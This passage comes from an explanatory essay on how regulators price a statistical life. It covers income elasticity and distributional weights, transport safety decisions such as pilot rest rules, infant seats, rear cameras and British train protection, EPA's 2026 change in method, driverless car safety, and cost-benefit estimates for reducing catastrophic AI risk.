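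DOT raises the value as the country's income grows, by an amount that depends on the income elasticity. *The value of a statistical life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.6, which DOT used until 2013. Later American studies gave figures between 1.3 and 1.6, and DOT settled on 1.0 as a compromise. It was unsure whether comparing rich and poor workers in one year can show how a whole country's VSL changes as it grows richer. If real earnings rise by 1% a year for 30 years, today's $14.2 million becomes $16.7 million at an elasticity of 0.55, $19.1 million at 1.0 and $21.8 million at 1.44.

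The choice of elasticity matters far more between countries. Scaling the American figure to a country with a tenth of American income gives about $4.0 million, $1.4 million or $0.5 million with the same three elasticities. The OECD's averages are $7.1 million for high-income countries and $0.9 million for the rest. The OECD also cites a survey that researchers repeated in China after 11 years, in which the VSL had risen 25-fold, implying an elasticity of about 3. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (2026) offers interim values for use until the World Health Organization updates its recommended methods. Because these values depend on income, the paper recommends that analysts report who gains and who loses as well as the totals.

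Distributional weights count a dollar for more if it belongs to a poor person, on the theory that she misses it more. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* presents them as feasible for many agencies and as a way to overcome bias against people with lower incomes. In safety rules, the weights can cancel out income differences in willingness to pay. Suppose willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, and a dollar's weight falls in the same proportion. A driver with half the typical income would pay about $24 for the car part that DOT values at $47. Her dollars count double, so the weighted benefit is $47, the same as for everyone else.

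DOT's single value thus acts like a weight on the benefits, but DOT puts no weight on the costs. With weights on both, a $40 part that the poor driver must buy herself counts as an $80 cost and fails the cost-benefit test. If people with twice the typical income paid $60 for it instead, the cost would count as $30 and the part would pass. Weighting both sides makes it easier to justify protecting the poor at the expense of the rich, and harder to justify making the poor pay for more safety than they want.

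### Broughel's case for replacing the measure

James Broughel, an economist at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, would give up willingness to pay altogether. Broughel (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Life*, proposes to value a death prevented by the money it saves society, as a rough guide to what the person would add to the country's productive capital. His argument has four parts:

- A dying billionaire with no heirs might spend his whole fortune on a few more hours of life. Society shouldn't match him, because the same money could save hundreds of others. Everyone values her own consumption above what the money could do elsewhere, and the billionaire only makes this easier to see.
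- People pay more to save a known victim than an unknown one, although the resources needed are the same.
- Money earns interest and lives don't. If $1 million would save two people now, it could save four once it had doubled in the bank, so it always seems better to wait.
- People who are not yet born can't bid for anything, so today's wages say nothing about what they would give up for more investment and growth.

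His measure would lower the value drastically. He cites an estimate that the average American's "human capital," the value of future earnings, is $421,000, and he expects his own measure to be lower still in most cases, because an employer can usually replace a worker who dies. For retired people it could be negative, since they consume more than they produce. He accepts that air pollution, which kills mostly the elderly, might then appear to save money, and calls this an ethical as well as an economic dilemma. He also admits that grandparents do valuable unpaid work and that his measure leaves out the nonfinancial parts of life. He answers that enjoyment is fleeting, while what people build goes on producing after they die.

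An obvious objection is that Broughel's measure repeats the main fault of the human capital method, which gave almost no value to the lives of retired people. Capital is also valuable only because it lets people live better or longer, so counting a healthy retirement as a loss treats the means as the end.

Broughel's examples are also weaker than they look. The VSL does not apply to the billionaire, whose risk of death is huge, and DOT's single value would count him for no more than anyone else. Discounting later lives along with later money removes the reason to wait, unless the VSL grows as fast as the discount rate. Broughel notes that exception, but it doesn't apply when earnings grow by about 1% a year and the discount rate is at least 3%. His point about people near the end of life is a good one, but the VSLY addresses most of it without counting anyone as worthless, and he grants that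 it may well be better than the VSL in many cases. Any measure based on present choices leaves out the unborn, but they might want safety as well as capital.

### How far the range would move a decision

The table compares these disputes using the car part that would prevent 50 deaths if fitted to 15 million vehicles. It shows the most the part could cost per car and still pass, counting only the deaths it would prevent.

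| Basis for the value | VSL | Highest cost per car |
|---|---|---|
| Average human capital | $0.4 million | $1.40 |
| DOT's value, cut by 80% for publication bias | $2.8 million | $9.50 |
| OECD's US average, in 2025 prices | $7.9 million | $26 |
| DOT's value | $14.2 million | $47 |
| Top of DOT's 2016 range, scaled up | $19.8 million | $66 |
| DOT's value, doubled as CPSC did for children | $28.4 million | $95 |

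Most decisions are less sensitive to the VSL than this one, because the costs of safety measures vary much more than estimates of the VSL. The median injury-prevention measure in Tengs's survey cost $48,000 per year of life saved in 1993 dollars, or a little over $100,000 today. It passes easily at Viscusi's $600,000 to $800,000, and would still narrowly pass after an 80% cut. It would fail at Broughel's values, since $421,000 spread over a 40-year-old's remaining years comes to less than $20,000 a year. The median measure against toxic substances, at $2.8 million per year of life in 1993 dollars, fails at every value in the table, even the doubled one.

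## What the price has decided in transport

DOT's guidance tells officials not to let the VSL alone settle safety decisions, which would mean adopting every measure that prevents a death for less than the VSL and rejecting every measure that costs more. Ford's memorandum on fuel tanks used the number that way. The table covers four decisions, three American and one British. The pilot-rest rule has two rows because the regulator treated passenger and cargo airlines differently.

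| Decision | Cost | Deaths prevented | Cost per death | Official value then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' rest, passenger airlines (2011) | $390 million over 10 years | About 60 | $6.5 million | $6.2 million | Adopted |
| Pilots' rest, cargo airlines (2011) | $306 million over 10 years | 2 to 4 | $75–150 million | $6.2 million | Rejected |
| Infant seats on aircraft (2005) | About $5 billion over 10 years | About 4, before any road deaths | $1.3 billion | $3.0 million | Rejected |
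| Rear cameras in cars (2014) | $546–620 million a year | 13 to 15 a year, plus injuries | $15.9–26.3 million | $9.1 million | Adopted |
| Automatic train protection (1995) | £750 million | About 50 | £14 million | £0.7 million on roads, about £2 million on rail | Rejected |

The cost per death for cameras is calculated by counting injuries as fractions of a death, while the other rows include only deaths. The cargo figure is based on the assumption that the rule would have prevented one fatal crash in ten years.

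### Tired pilots

In February 2009 a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. Congress responded in 2010 by ordering the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the DOT agency that regulates flying, to rewrite its limits on pilots' working hours. The first proposal covered both passenger and cargo airlines. FAA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2010) put the proposal's cost at $1.25 billion over ten years and its benefits at $659 million. After discounting, the benefits would have equaled the costs only if the FAA had valued each prevented death at $12.6 million, about twice the $6.0 million it was using.

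The final rule, which the FAA issued in December 2011, cost less than a third as much. The agency had dropped cargo airlines, most of the requirement that flights keep to their published schedules, and much of the extra training. FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) bases its estimate of deaths prevented on the six passenger accidents of the previous decade in which fatigue had played a part. Officials scored how likely the new limits would have been to prevent each one. The average score was 52.5%, which gave about six deaths prevented a year. At $6.2 million each, plus a little for the aircraft saved, the benefits came to $376 million over ten years, just short of the $390 million cost. After discounting at 7%, the benefits were $247 million and the costs $297 million.

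The FAA made a second estimate. Three of the six accidents had killed everyone aboard, so it expected the rule to prevent 1.575 such crashes in ten years (3 × 0.525). It assumed each would involve an 88-seat regional jet carrying 72 people, which made each prevented crash worth $455 million and raised the total benefit to $716 million. The FAA also cited the pilots' long-term health, which it had not priced. Because there were so few crashes, the assumed size of the plane changed the result as much as doubling the VSL would have.

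For cargo airlines, no assumption about plane size could make the rule's benefits exceed its cost, because a cargo plane carries only two to four people. The FAA valued preventing one crash at $20 million to $33 million, against a cost of $306 million, so the rule would have had to prevent at least nine fatal cargo crashes in a decade to break even. The Independent Pilots Association, a pilots' union, sued. Its president said that Congress had not meant the FAA to deal with fatigue "only if the price-is-right," according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012).

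While preparing its defense, the agency found errors in its cargo figures and asked the court to wait. The corrected numbers, in FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014), weakened the pilots' case: a cost of $452 million and benefits of $3 million to $10 million. Even on the higher estimate, airlines would have spent $45 for every dollar of benefit. Citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Whitman*, the unions also argued that the FAA had no right to weigh cost because Congress hadn't mentioned it. The FAA replied that Congress had let it consider any other matter it thought appropriate. It also cited a 2009 case in which the Court held that a water-pollution law that didn't mention cost let the regulator decide whether to consider it. A federal appeals court sided with the FAA in 2016.

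The price clearly decided the cargo question. For passenger flights, Congress had already required a rule, and the price mainly affected how strict it was. The cargo decision is hard to defend to cargo pilots. The FAA wrote that the causes of fatigue are universal, so a cargo pilot is as tired as any other after a long night, but he has less protection because fewer people would die with him. Frick's test, which compares one person's risk with one customer's loss, would probably favor him, since the cost per parcel would be tiny. But at $75 million or more per death prevented, the same money could prevent many more deaths almost anywhere else in transport.

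### Infants on laps

U.S. airlines let a child under two fly free, unrestrained on an adult's lap. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, has pointed out that by the mid-1980s every state required young children to ride in safety seats in cars. In 1997 a White House commission recommended that the FAA require child seats on planes too. About 150 people and organizations commented, the great majority in favor, but the FAA refused in 2005.

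The FAA's main reason for not requiring safety seats for young children on planes was that parents would have to buy the child a ticket, and some would drive instead. Driving is far more dangerous than flying, and it would put the whole family at risk. FAA's *Child Restraint Systems* (2005) also cites a 2003 medical study that left out these road deaths and still found a cost of about $1.3 billion per death prevented if a round-trip ticket for the child cost $200. That was more than 400 times the VSL at the time.

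The fullest version of the argument is in FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011), which works through it step by step:

- The average party with an infant has 2.2 other travelers, so one more ticket raises the family's cost by 45%.
- The FAA assumed that this would push a third of such families onto the road for trips under 500 miles, 22% for trips of 500 to 749 miles, and fewer for longer ones. Over ten years that makes 11.3 million diverted trips, or 14% of the total.
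- Those trips would add 6.4 billion miles of driving.
- Family cars on interstate highways would cause about 11.3 deaths per billion miles, a rate the FAA had already lowered because parents with children aboard drive more carefully.

Multiplying the last two figures gives 72 more road deaths in ten years. The FAA weighed these against at most one infant saved, because safety seats would have prevented only three deaths on airliners in 32 years and none in the last 17.

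The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Nobody had measured how many families would switch, and the FAA chose its percentages partly because most travelers already drive such distances. But those who still fly a short route may have strong reasons to. UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths it prevents* (2003) reports the researchers' more cautious estimate that child seats would prevent about four deaths in ten years and that road deaths would exceed this number once 5 to 10% of families drove. If 14% switched, their figures would imply roughly six to eleven road deaths instead of 72, which is still more than the four infants saved. On the FAA's own figures, the rule would do more harm than good once about one family in 500 switched.

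The NTSB objected, repeating its view that infants deserve the same protection as other passengers, according to the aviation news service AIN (2006). It is uncomfortable to leave one group of passengers unrestrained for the sake of families who might otherwise drive. Supporters of the rule suggested spreading the cost of the seats over all tickets. The FAA answered that planes were 83% full, so most families would have to pay in full. That is a good reason not to count on airlines giving away empty seats, but a law could make them share the cost. Infants are about 1% of passengers, so fares would rise by around 1%, which would lead few people to drive.

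The VSL hardly mattered as the FAA framed the problem. The agency compared deaths in the air with deaths on the road, so someone who refuses to put any price on life would reach the same verdict. If the cost were spread over everyone, the VSL would matter, because the rule would cause almost no road deaths to offset the infants saved and would fail only because it cost more than $1 billion per death prevented.

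### Rear cameras

The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007, which became law in February 2008, is named after a two-year-old whose father backed over him in the driveway. It required NHTSA to expand the area behind a vehicle that drivers must be able to see. The agency delayed its final rule several times, partly to gather more data on costs and benefits, and in September 2013 safety groups asked a court to make the agency issue it, according to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine. NHTSA issued the rule in spring 2014.

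Vehicles moving in reverse killed about 267 people a year, and cars and other light vehicles caused 210 of those deaths. About a third of those 210 victims were under five. In tests, drivers with sensors alone often ignored the warning, or paused and then kept going. Extra mirrors didn't help either. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) estimates that cameras would prevent 28 to 33% of these 210 deaths, or 58 to 69 a year, once every car on the road had one.

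The rule itself would achieve less than that, because carmakers were adding cameras anyway. NHTSA expected 73% of new cars to have them by 2018, so it credited the rule only with the rest. It estimated that the rule would prevent 13 to 15 deaths and more than 1,100 injuries a year, at a cost of $546 million to $620 million. The priced benefits were $265 million to $396 million. The cost per equivalent death prevented was $15.9 million to $26.3 million, about two to three times DOT's VSL of $9.1 million.

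NHTSA issued the rule anyway, citing reasons it said the VSL did not capture. It stressed most that many of these drivers kill their own children. It also pointed out that children, older people and people with disabilities can do little to protect themselves from a reversing car, and that cameras make parking easier. The American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation, called the balance of costs and benefits "upside-down" in its *Regulation Review*.

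To make up the rule's yearly shortfall, the unpriced benefits would have to be worth $161 million to $315 million, or an extra $11 million to $24 million for each of the 13 to 15 deaths prevented. Doubling the value of a child's life, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission later did, would not have closed the gap, because most of the victims were adults. Easier parking might have closed it, since the rule added cameras to about 4.3 million cars a year, and plenty of drivers would pay the shortfall of $37 to $73 per car for a camera they use every day. That argument is weaker because these were the cars whose makers were not expected to offer a camera without the rule.

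In this case Congress overrode the price. NHTSA believed it could not leave out any type of vehicle, and it responded to the cost by looking for the cheapest rule that worked. It gave carmakers as long to comply as the act allowed and dropped a requirement for screen brightness. But it also spent years refining estimates that could not change whether it had to act, and people died in the meantime, though the carmakers' own progress reduced the harm from the delay.

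### Trains that run through red signals

In 1988, a wiring fault caused a train crash near Clapham Junction in London that killed 35 people. The inquiry recommended that British Rail, the state railway, install automatic train protection (ATP) across its network. ATP is a computer system that brakes a train if the driver goes too fast or is about to pass a red signal. It would not have prevented the Clapham crash, because the signal failed to show red, but the inquiry also covered railway safety more widely.

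British Rail tried automatic train protection (ATP) on two routes and estimated that fitting it across the network would cost £750 million and save about 50 lives, or roughly £14 million per life, according to the trade magazine StrategicRisk. The official value of a life on the roads was then about £700,000, and railways might justify about £2 million. At the railway figure, ATP would have had to save some 375 lives to break even. The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament in March 1995 that the accidents ATP could prevent accounted for only about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides, according to Hansard (1995), the official record of debates. The government decided against fitting it nationwide. A minister later explained that doing so was "not reasonably practicable," the test in British safety law, because costs far outweighed benefits,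 though ATP might be justified on some lines (Hansard, 1997). *The Economics of Automatic Train Protection in Britain* (1996), a journal article, reviewed the decision and gave the same account of the costs and benefits.

On September 19, 1997, a high-speed train passed red signals at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven passengers. The driver had been packing his bag, and neither the train's ordinary warning system nor its ATP was switched on, according to Railway Gazette (1999). The operator, Great Western Trains, paid a record fine of £1.5 million. The train was part of the pilot scheme, and Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* states that working ATP would have prevented the crash. Southall is therefore poor evidence against the 1995 decision, because the railway had already paid for the equipment on that route and wasn't using it.

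Ladbroke Grove, two miles from the London terminus on the same line, is a harder case. On October 5, 1999, a local train without ATP passed a red signal there and collided with an express, killing 31 people. But a cheaper device, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), would probably have prevented this crash too, according to *Delays that kill* in the London Review of Books. Like ATP, TPWS brakes a train that passes a red signal, although it can't safely stop one going much faster than 75 miles an hour. In August 1999, eight weeks before the crash, the government published regulations that required railways to fit TPWS.

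The two crashes do not prove the calculation wrong. Together they killed 38 people, three-quarters of the number that British Rail had expected ATP to save in total. But doubling the estimate to 100 lives would only lower the cost to £7.5 million per life, still nearly four times the railway value. Andrew Evans, a professor of transport safety, told BBC News (1999) after Ladbroke Grove that the decision had been correct and that nobody had made it "coldly or heartlessly."

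The better criticism is that for years the choice seemed to be ATP or nothing. Another BBC News (1999) report gave government figures of about £17 million per life saved for full ATP and £4.6 million to £6.5 million for TPWS. The railway company expected TPWS to prevent about 65% of the relevant accidents for about 20% of the cost of ATP. If those proportions are applied to the original estimate of £750 million and 50 lives, choosing ATP over TPWS would have cost an extra £600 million to save about 17 more people, or around £34 million each. An early cost-benefit comparison of the two would have made a strong case for TPWS.

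ATP was rejected because of its cost per life saved, but that test doesn't explain why the government required TPWS, which also cost two or three times the railway value per life. British safety law demands a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and ministers had the Southall crash in mind. Since TPWS came in, no British train has caused a disaster on the scale of Ladbroke Grove by passing a red signal.

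### When EPA stopped pricing some deaths

Each of these regulators had a price and could explain a departure from it. In January 2026, by contrast, EPA stopped assigning a dollar value to the health gains from cutting ozone and fine particles, the soot and droplets small enough to pass through the lungs into the blood. These gains, most of them early deaths prevented, had long supplied most of the benefits in its analyses of air rules. The change appeared in the economic analysis of a rule for new gas turbines, which power plants use.

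EPA argued that its earlier figures had suggested more precision than the science could support. The estimates do depend on a long chain of calculations. Analysts must estimate how many tons of pollution a rule will remove, how much cleaner the air will be, how many fewer people will die as a result, and what each death is worth. The number of deaths prevented is the most disputed, especially where the air is already fairly clean and analysts must attribute a small change in deaths to a small change in pollution. EPA said it would keep reporting the tons of pollution removed and would return to dollar values once it trusted the models. It also denied that leaving a benefit unpriced meant ignoring it.

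Critics answered that uncertainty calls for a range of values, as DOT uses for the VSL, and that leaving out the number in practice sets the value at zero. EPA still puts a dollar figure on costs, which are also uncertain. Richard Revesz, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Biden, considered the change contrary to the agency's basic mission.

The critics have the better of this argument, as one of EPA's own estimates suggests. In 2024 it tightened the national limit on fine particles and predicted that the change would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032, with net benefits of up to $46 billion for a cost of about $590 million. If the models had overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still have been nearly eight times the cost. Uncertainty of that size is no reason to treat the result as unknown. (Since *Whitman* bars EPA from considering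 cost when it sets that limit, the new policy does not directly threaten it.)

The policy matters more for rules where the law lets EPA weigh cost, such as those for vehicles. In February 2026 the agency repealed its greenhouse-gas limits for cars and trucks and announced savings of more than $1.3 trillion. That total put no dollar value on deaths from the additional fine particles and ozone. Two years earlier, EPA had valued the cleaner air from its newest car standards at about $13 billion a year. The repeal kept those standards' limits on ordinary pollutants, so the loss would be smaller than that. EPA's main argument for the repeal was that it had never had the legal power to set greenhouse-gas limits. Pricing the deaths would have reduced the announced savings but probably would not have prevented the repeal.

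The new method can change whether a rule appears worthwhile. If a rule costs $100 million a year and prevents 50 deaths from fine particles, it costs $2 million per death prevented and easily passes at any VSL that a federal agency now uses. Under the new method, which puts no price on those deaths, the summary of the same rule shows a loss of $100 million and the tons of pollution cut. A reader who wants the cost per death prevented has to estimate the deaths herself.

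Ackerman and Heinzerling complained about unpriced benefits as part of a case against cost-benefit analysis itself, whereas EPA kept the analysis and removed only the price. Sweden's Vision Zero also rejects a price on death, but its main target is the number of deaths. NHTSA's camera rule shows that officials can give weight to things they haven't priced, but NHTSA was acting on an order from Congress and published its estimate of the lives at stake.

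### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars pose the AI risk closest to the ones that transport regulators already price. Crashes happen often enough to count, each kills few people, and companies must report them to NHTSA. The best evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a 2025 article in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same areas. They found about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, show about 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

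These are Waymo's own studies, although the crash reports behind them are public. They cover only Waymo's cars, in cities it chose, mostly in good weather, and are no evidence about competitors. They also provide little evidence about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so ordinary drivers would have caused only one or two deaths over Waymo's 127 million miles.

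In 2016 two researchers at RAND, the think tank where the history of the VSL began, calculated how many miles a fleet would need. If the true death rate is r per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95% sure that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, this chance has to be below 5% at the human rate, which requires:

n = 3.0 / r

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death, and many more if anyone dies. The injury record is therefore the most useful evidence for now, and it makes a lower death rate likely.

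Regulators apply the VSL to some automated systems. In 2024 NHTSA ordered carmakers to put automatic emergency braking in nearly all new cars. It expected the rule to prevent at least 360 deaths a year at an annual cost of about $354 million, or less than $1 million per death prevented, so the rule easily passed the cost-benefit test. But no American regulator uses the VSL to decide whether a driverless car may operate. A carmaker certifies for itself that its vehicle meets federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. States such as California issue permits based on testing, insurance and conduct. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard without pricing deaths, under which self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

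Trust can outweigh the crash rate in these decisions. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month without asking whether its cars killed or injured fewer people per mile than human drivers. The state accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxis a year later.

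About 40,000 people die on United States roads each year. If driverless cars replaced every driver and cut those deaths by 80%, they would prevent 32,000 deaths a year, but 8,000 people would still die. In 2017 RAND researchers simulated two policies, one that allowed the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver and one that waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands, partly because the cars improve as they drive. As with infant seats, the choice is between different numbers of deaths, so the VSL has no role in it.

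The price would matter for the 8,000. If an extra sensor added $1,000 to each of 16 million new cars a year and eventually prevented 1,000 deaths annually, it would cost $16 million per death prevented and narrowly fail a cost-benefit test at today's VSL. A regulator that rejected the sensor for that reason would be accepting deaths that a machine caused and a company could have prevented, the kind of decision that made jurors so angry in Viscusi's experiments.

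There are good reasons to ask for more than a 10% improvement. The average includes drunk and reckless drivers, so a careful person might be safer driving than riding in a car only slightly safer than average. Pedestrians and cyclists didn't choose the technology, though a regulator can still justify it to them if their own risk falls, as Waymo's figures suggest it has. Early crashes could also turn the public against the cars and delay a technology that would save many more people later. The RAND comparison largely leaves out this possibility.

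Every car in a fleet also runs the same software, so one fault can affect them all, whereas a human driver's mistake doesn't spread to other drivers. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 vehicles after its taxis had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Texas and Georgia. One update could fix every car, but a bad update could give them all a new fault overnight, however safe the previous version had been.

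## The case for pricing AI catastrophes in the same way

Some economists and philosophers think governments can price an AI catastrophe that could kill billions of people in the same way as a bad software update that might kill dozens in a fleet of driverless taxis. The calculation doesn't depend on whether people would die separately or together, so even a tiny cut in a risk that everyone shares has a large value. A measure that lowered each of 340 million Americans' risk of death by 1 in 100,000 would prevent 3,400 expected deaths, worth $48 billion at DOT's value of $14.2 million per death.

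In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge in Chicago, used values of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid threats to human survival. Shulman and Thornley cite him as a precedent for their own version in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Posner also saw that if analysts count everybody who might ever be born, almost any sacrifice by people now alive would be worth a slightly lower chance of extinction, because the number of possible future people is so large.

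Shulman and Thornley want to avoid that conclusion. Longtermists, who care particularly about humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be terrible mainly because future generations would never exist. Many voters don't accept this premise, and a government that acted on it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for projects like sealed underground colonies. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy could keep up such a policy. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing.

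### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They also expect it to cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They work out the benefit to Americans alone:

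- The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. The package therefore lowers each American's risk by at least 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, it prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of DOT's range for 2021, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the benefit comes only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7%, the benefit shrinks to $646 billion.

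The package passes, with benefits about 1.6 times its cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share of the benefits alone is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

The table repeats the calculation with DOT's current VSL of $14.2 million. The rows marked "arithmetic" apply Shulman and Thornley's method to that value, and the other rows are their own figures.

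| Cut in risk | VSL | Discount rate | Value of the benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.1 points (arithmetic) | $14.2 million | 7% | $1.31 trillion | $3.30 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |
| 0.5 points (arithmetic) | $14.2 million | 3% | $9.69 trillion | $24 |

Doubling the VSL doubles the benefit, but the assumed cut in risk matters more, and the figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that differ wherever we are uncertain about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar but say they lack the space to defend it fully. Their best guess is 0.5 points. With a VSL of $14.2 million and a 7% discount rate, the package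 would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.03 points, or 1 world in 3,300.

From published estimates, they put an average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe at about 1% over the decade. The benefit would be the same if the risk were 0.5% or 5%, as long as the package still removed 0.1 percentage points. They need the total only to check whether a cut of that size is believable.

Shulman and Thornley also test the package against a standard from health economics, a maximum cost for one year of life in good health. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is $412 billion and the package barely passes. At the older and more familiar $50,000, the benefit would halve and the package as a whole would fail, although they believe many of its parts would still pass.

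### How much of the package is about AI

AI accounts for very little of the cost. Shulman and Thornley itemize $319.6 billion of spending and round it up to $400 billion. About $300 billion of the itemized total would go to pandemic measures, such as vaccine prototypes, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. Nuclear measures would get up to $10 billion, as would AI safety and governance.

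The pandemic measures can be justified without the argument about global catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1%. Cutting it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. This is an ordinary cost-benefit case based on historical frequency, much like the case for a safer railway crossing.

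No such record exists for AI. But the AI part of the package would have to achieve very little to justify its $10 billion cost. At $14.2 million per death and a 7% discount rate, it breaks even if it prevents about 1,400 expected American deaths. On Shulman and Thornley's definition of a catastrophe, that means lowering its probability by about 1 in 130,000. It is hard to argue confidently that a decade of well-funded safety research would achieve less than that, but also hard to show that it would achieve that much, since the research might fail or might help companies build more powerful systems sooner.

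If other countries are counted, the case becomes stronger, because Americans are fewer than one in twenty of the people whom the package would protect. This also gives each government a reason to wait for others to pay. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 points. At a benefit of $646 billion, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the bill. (At $14.2 million per death, the United States could justify it alone.)

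Longtermists might object that a government counting only present people would stop spending too early. Shulman and Thornley reply that the extra spending would add little, since the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and the rest overlap with them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts spreading and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilization, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first probability, which would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Better detection might then halve the second, but this would cut the total by only 0.25 points, because the risk would already have fallen to 0.5%.

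Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley would include longtermist values by counting what people are willing to pay to act on them. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to help humanity recover from a disaster, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Schelling might have accepted this extension of the method, since it still relies on what living people would give up.

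### Jones's three factors

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package is worth its cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school who studies long-run growth, asks how large the budget should be. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. He finds the comparison suggestive but doesn't rest his case on it, partly because there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

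Jones's basic calculation uses a VSL of $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year of GDP per person. If the danger will arrive within 10 to 20 years, spreading the $100,000 over that period comes to 5 to 10% of income each year. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that, so Jones needs a formula that includes how much the spending reduces the risk.

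He imagines a typical person who divides her income between consumption and safety. She should keep adding to the safety budget until the last dollar costs her as much satisfaction now as it is worth to her in extra chances of survival. Rearranging that condition gives:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety. The first factor, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second, δ, is the risk of extinction. The third, V, is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and average consumption is $56,000 a year, V is about 180. Jones considers 0.01 a low value for η and 1% a reasonable value for δ. These values imply that spending should be at least 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

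The effectiveness of spending and the remaining risk both change as spending rises, so Jones also builds a fuller model with these inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range in his simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
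| Value of a person's remaining life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value of future generations | None | None |

In the model's baseline, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which for the United States would be more than $4 trillion a year. This spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving either the initial risk or the value of life reduces the budget to 8.3% of GDP. If only 20% of the risk is removable, the budget is 5.9%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the budget to 29.5%.

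Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across all the runs, compared with 15.8% if the baseline inputs are right. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. In the runs where it was above zero, it averaged about 12%. A government that had to pick one budget without knowing which inputs were right would not necessarily pick the mean.

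### When the model says to spend nothing

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar is worth less than a dollar in extra survival. Jones approximates the condition like this:

(share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes) × (years until the danger arrives) × (willingness to pay) < 1

Willingness to pay here is the value, in years of GDP per person, of removing all the removable risk. A 40-year-old who reaches the danger in ten years will have 30 years left, so Jones scales the value of her life down to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Removing half of a 1% risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP (0.5 × 1% × 120). The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1, so some spending is worthwhile.

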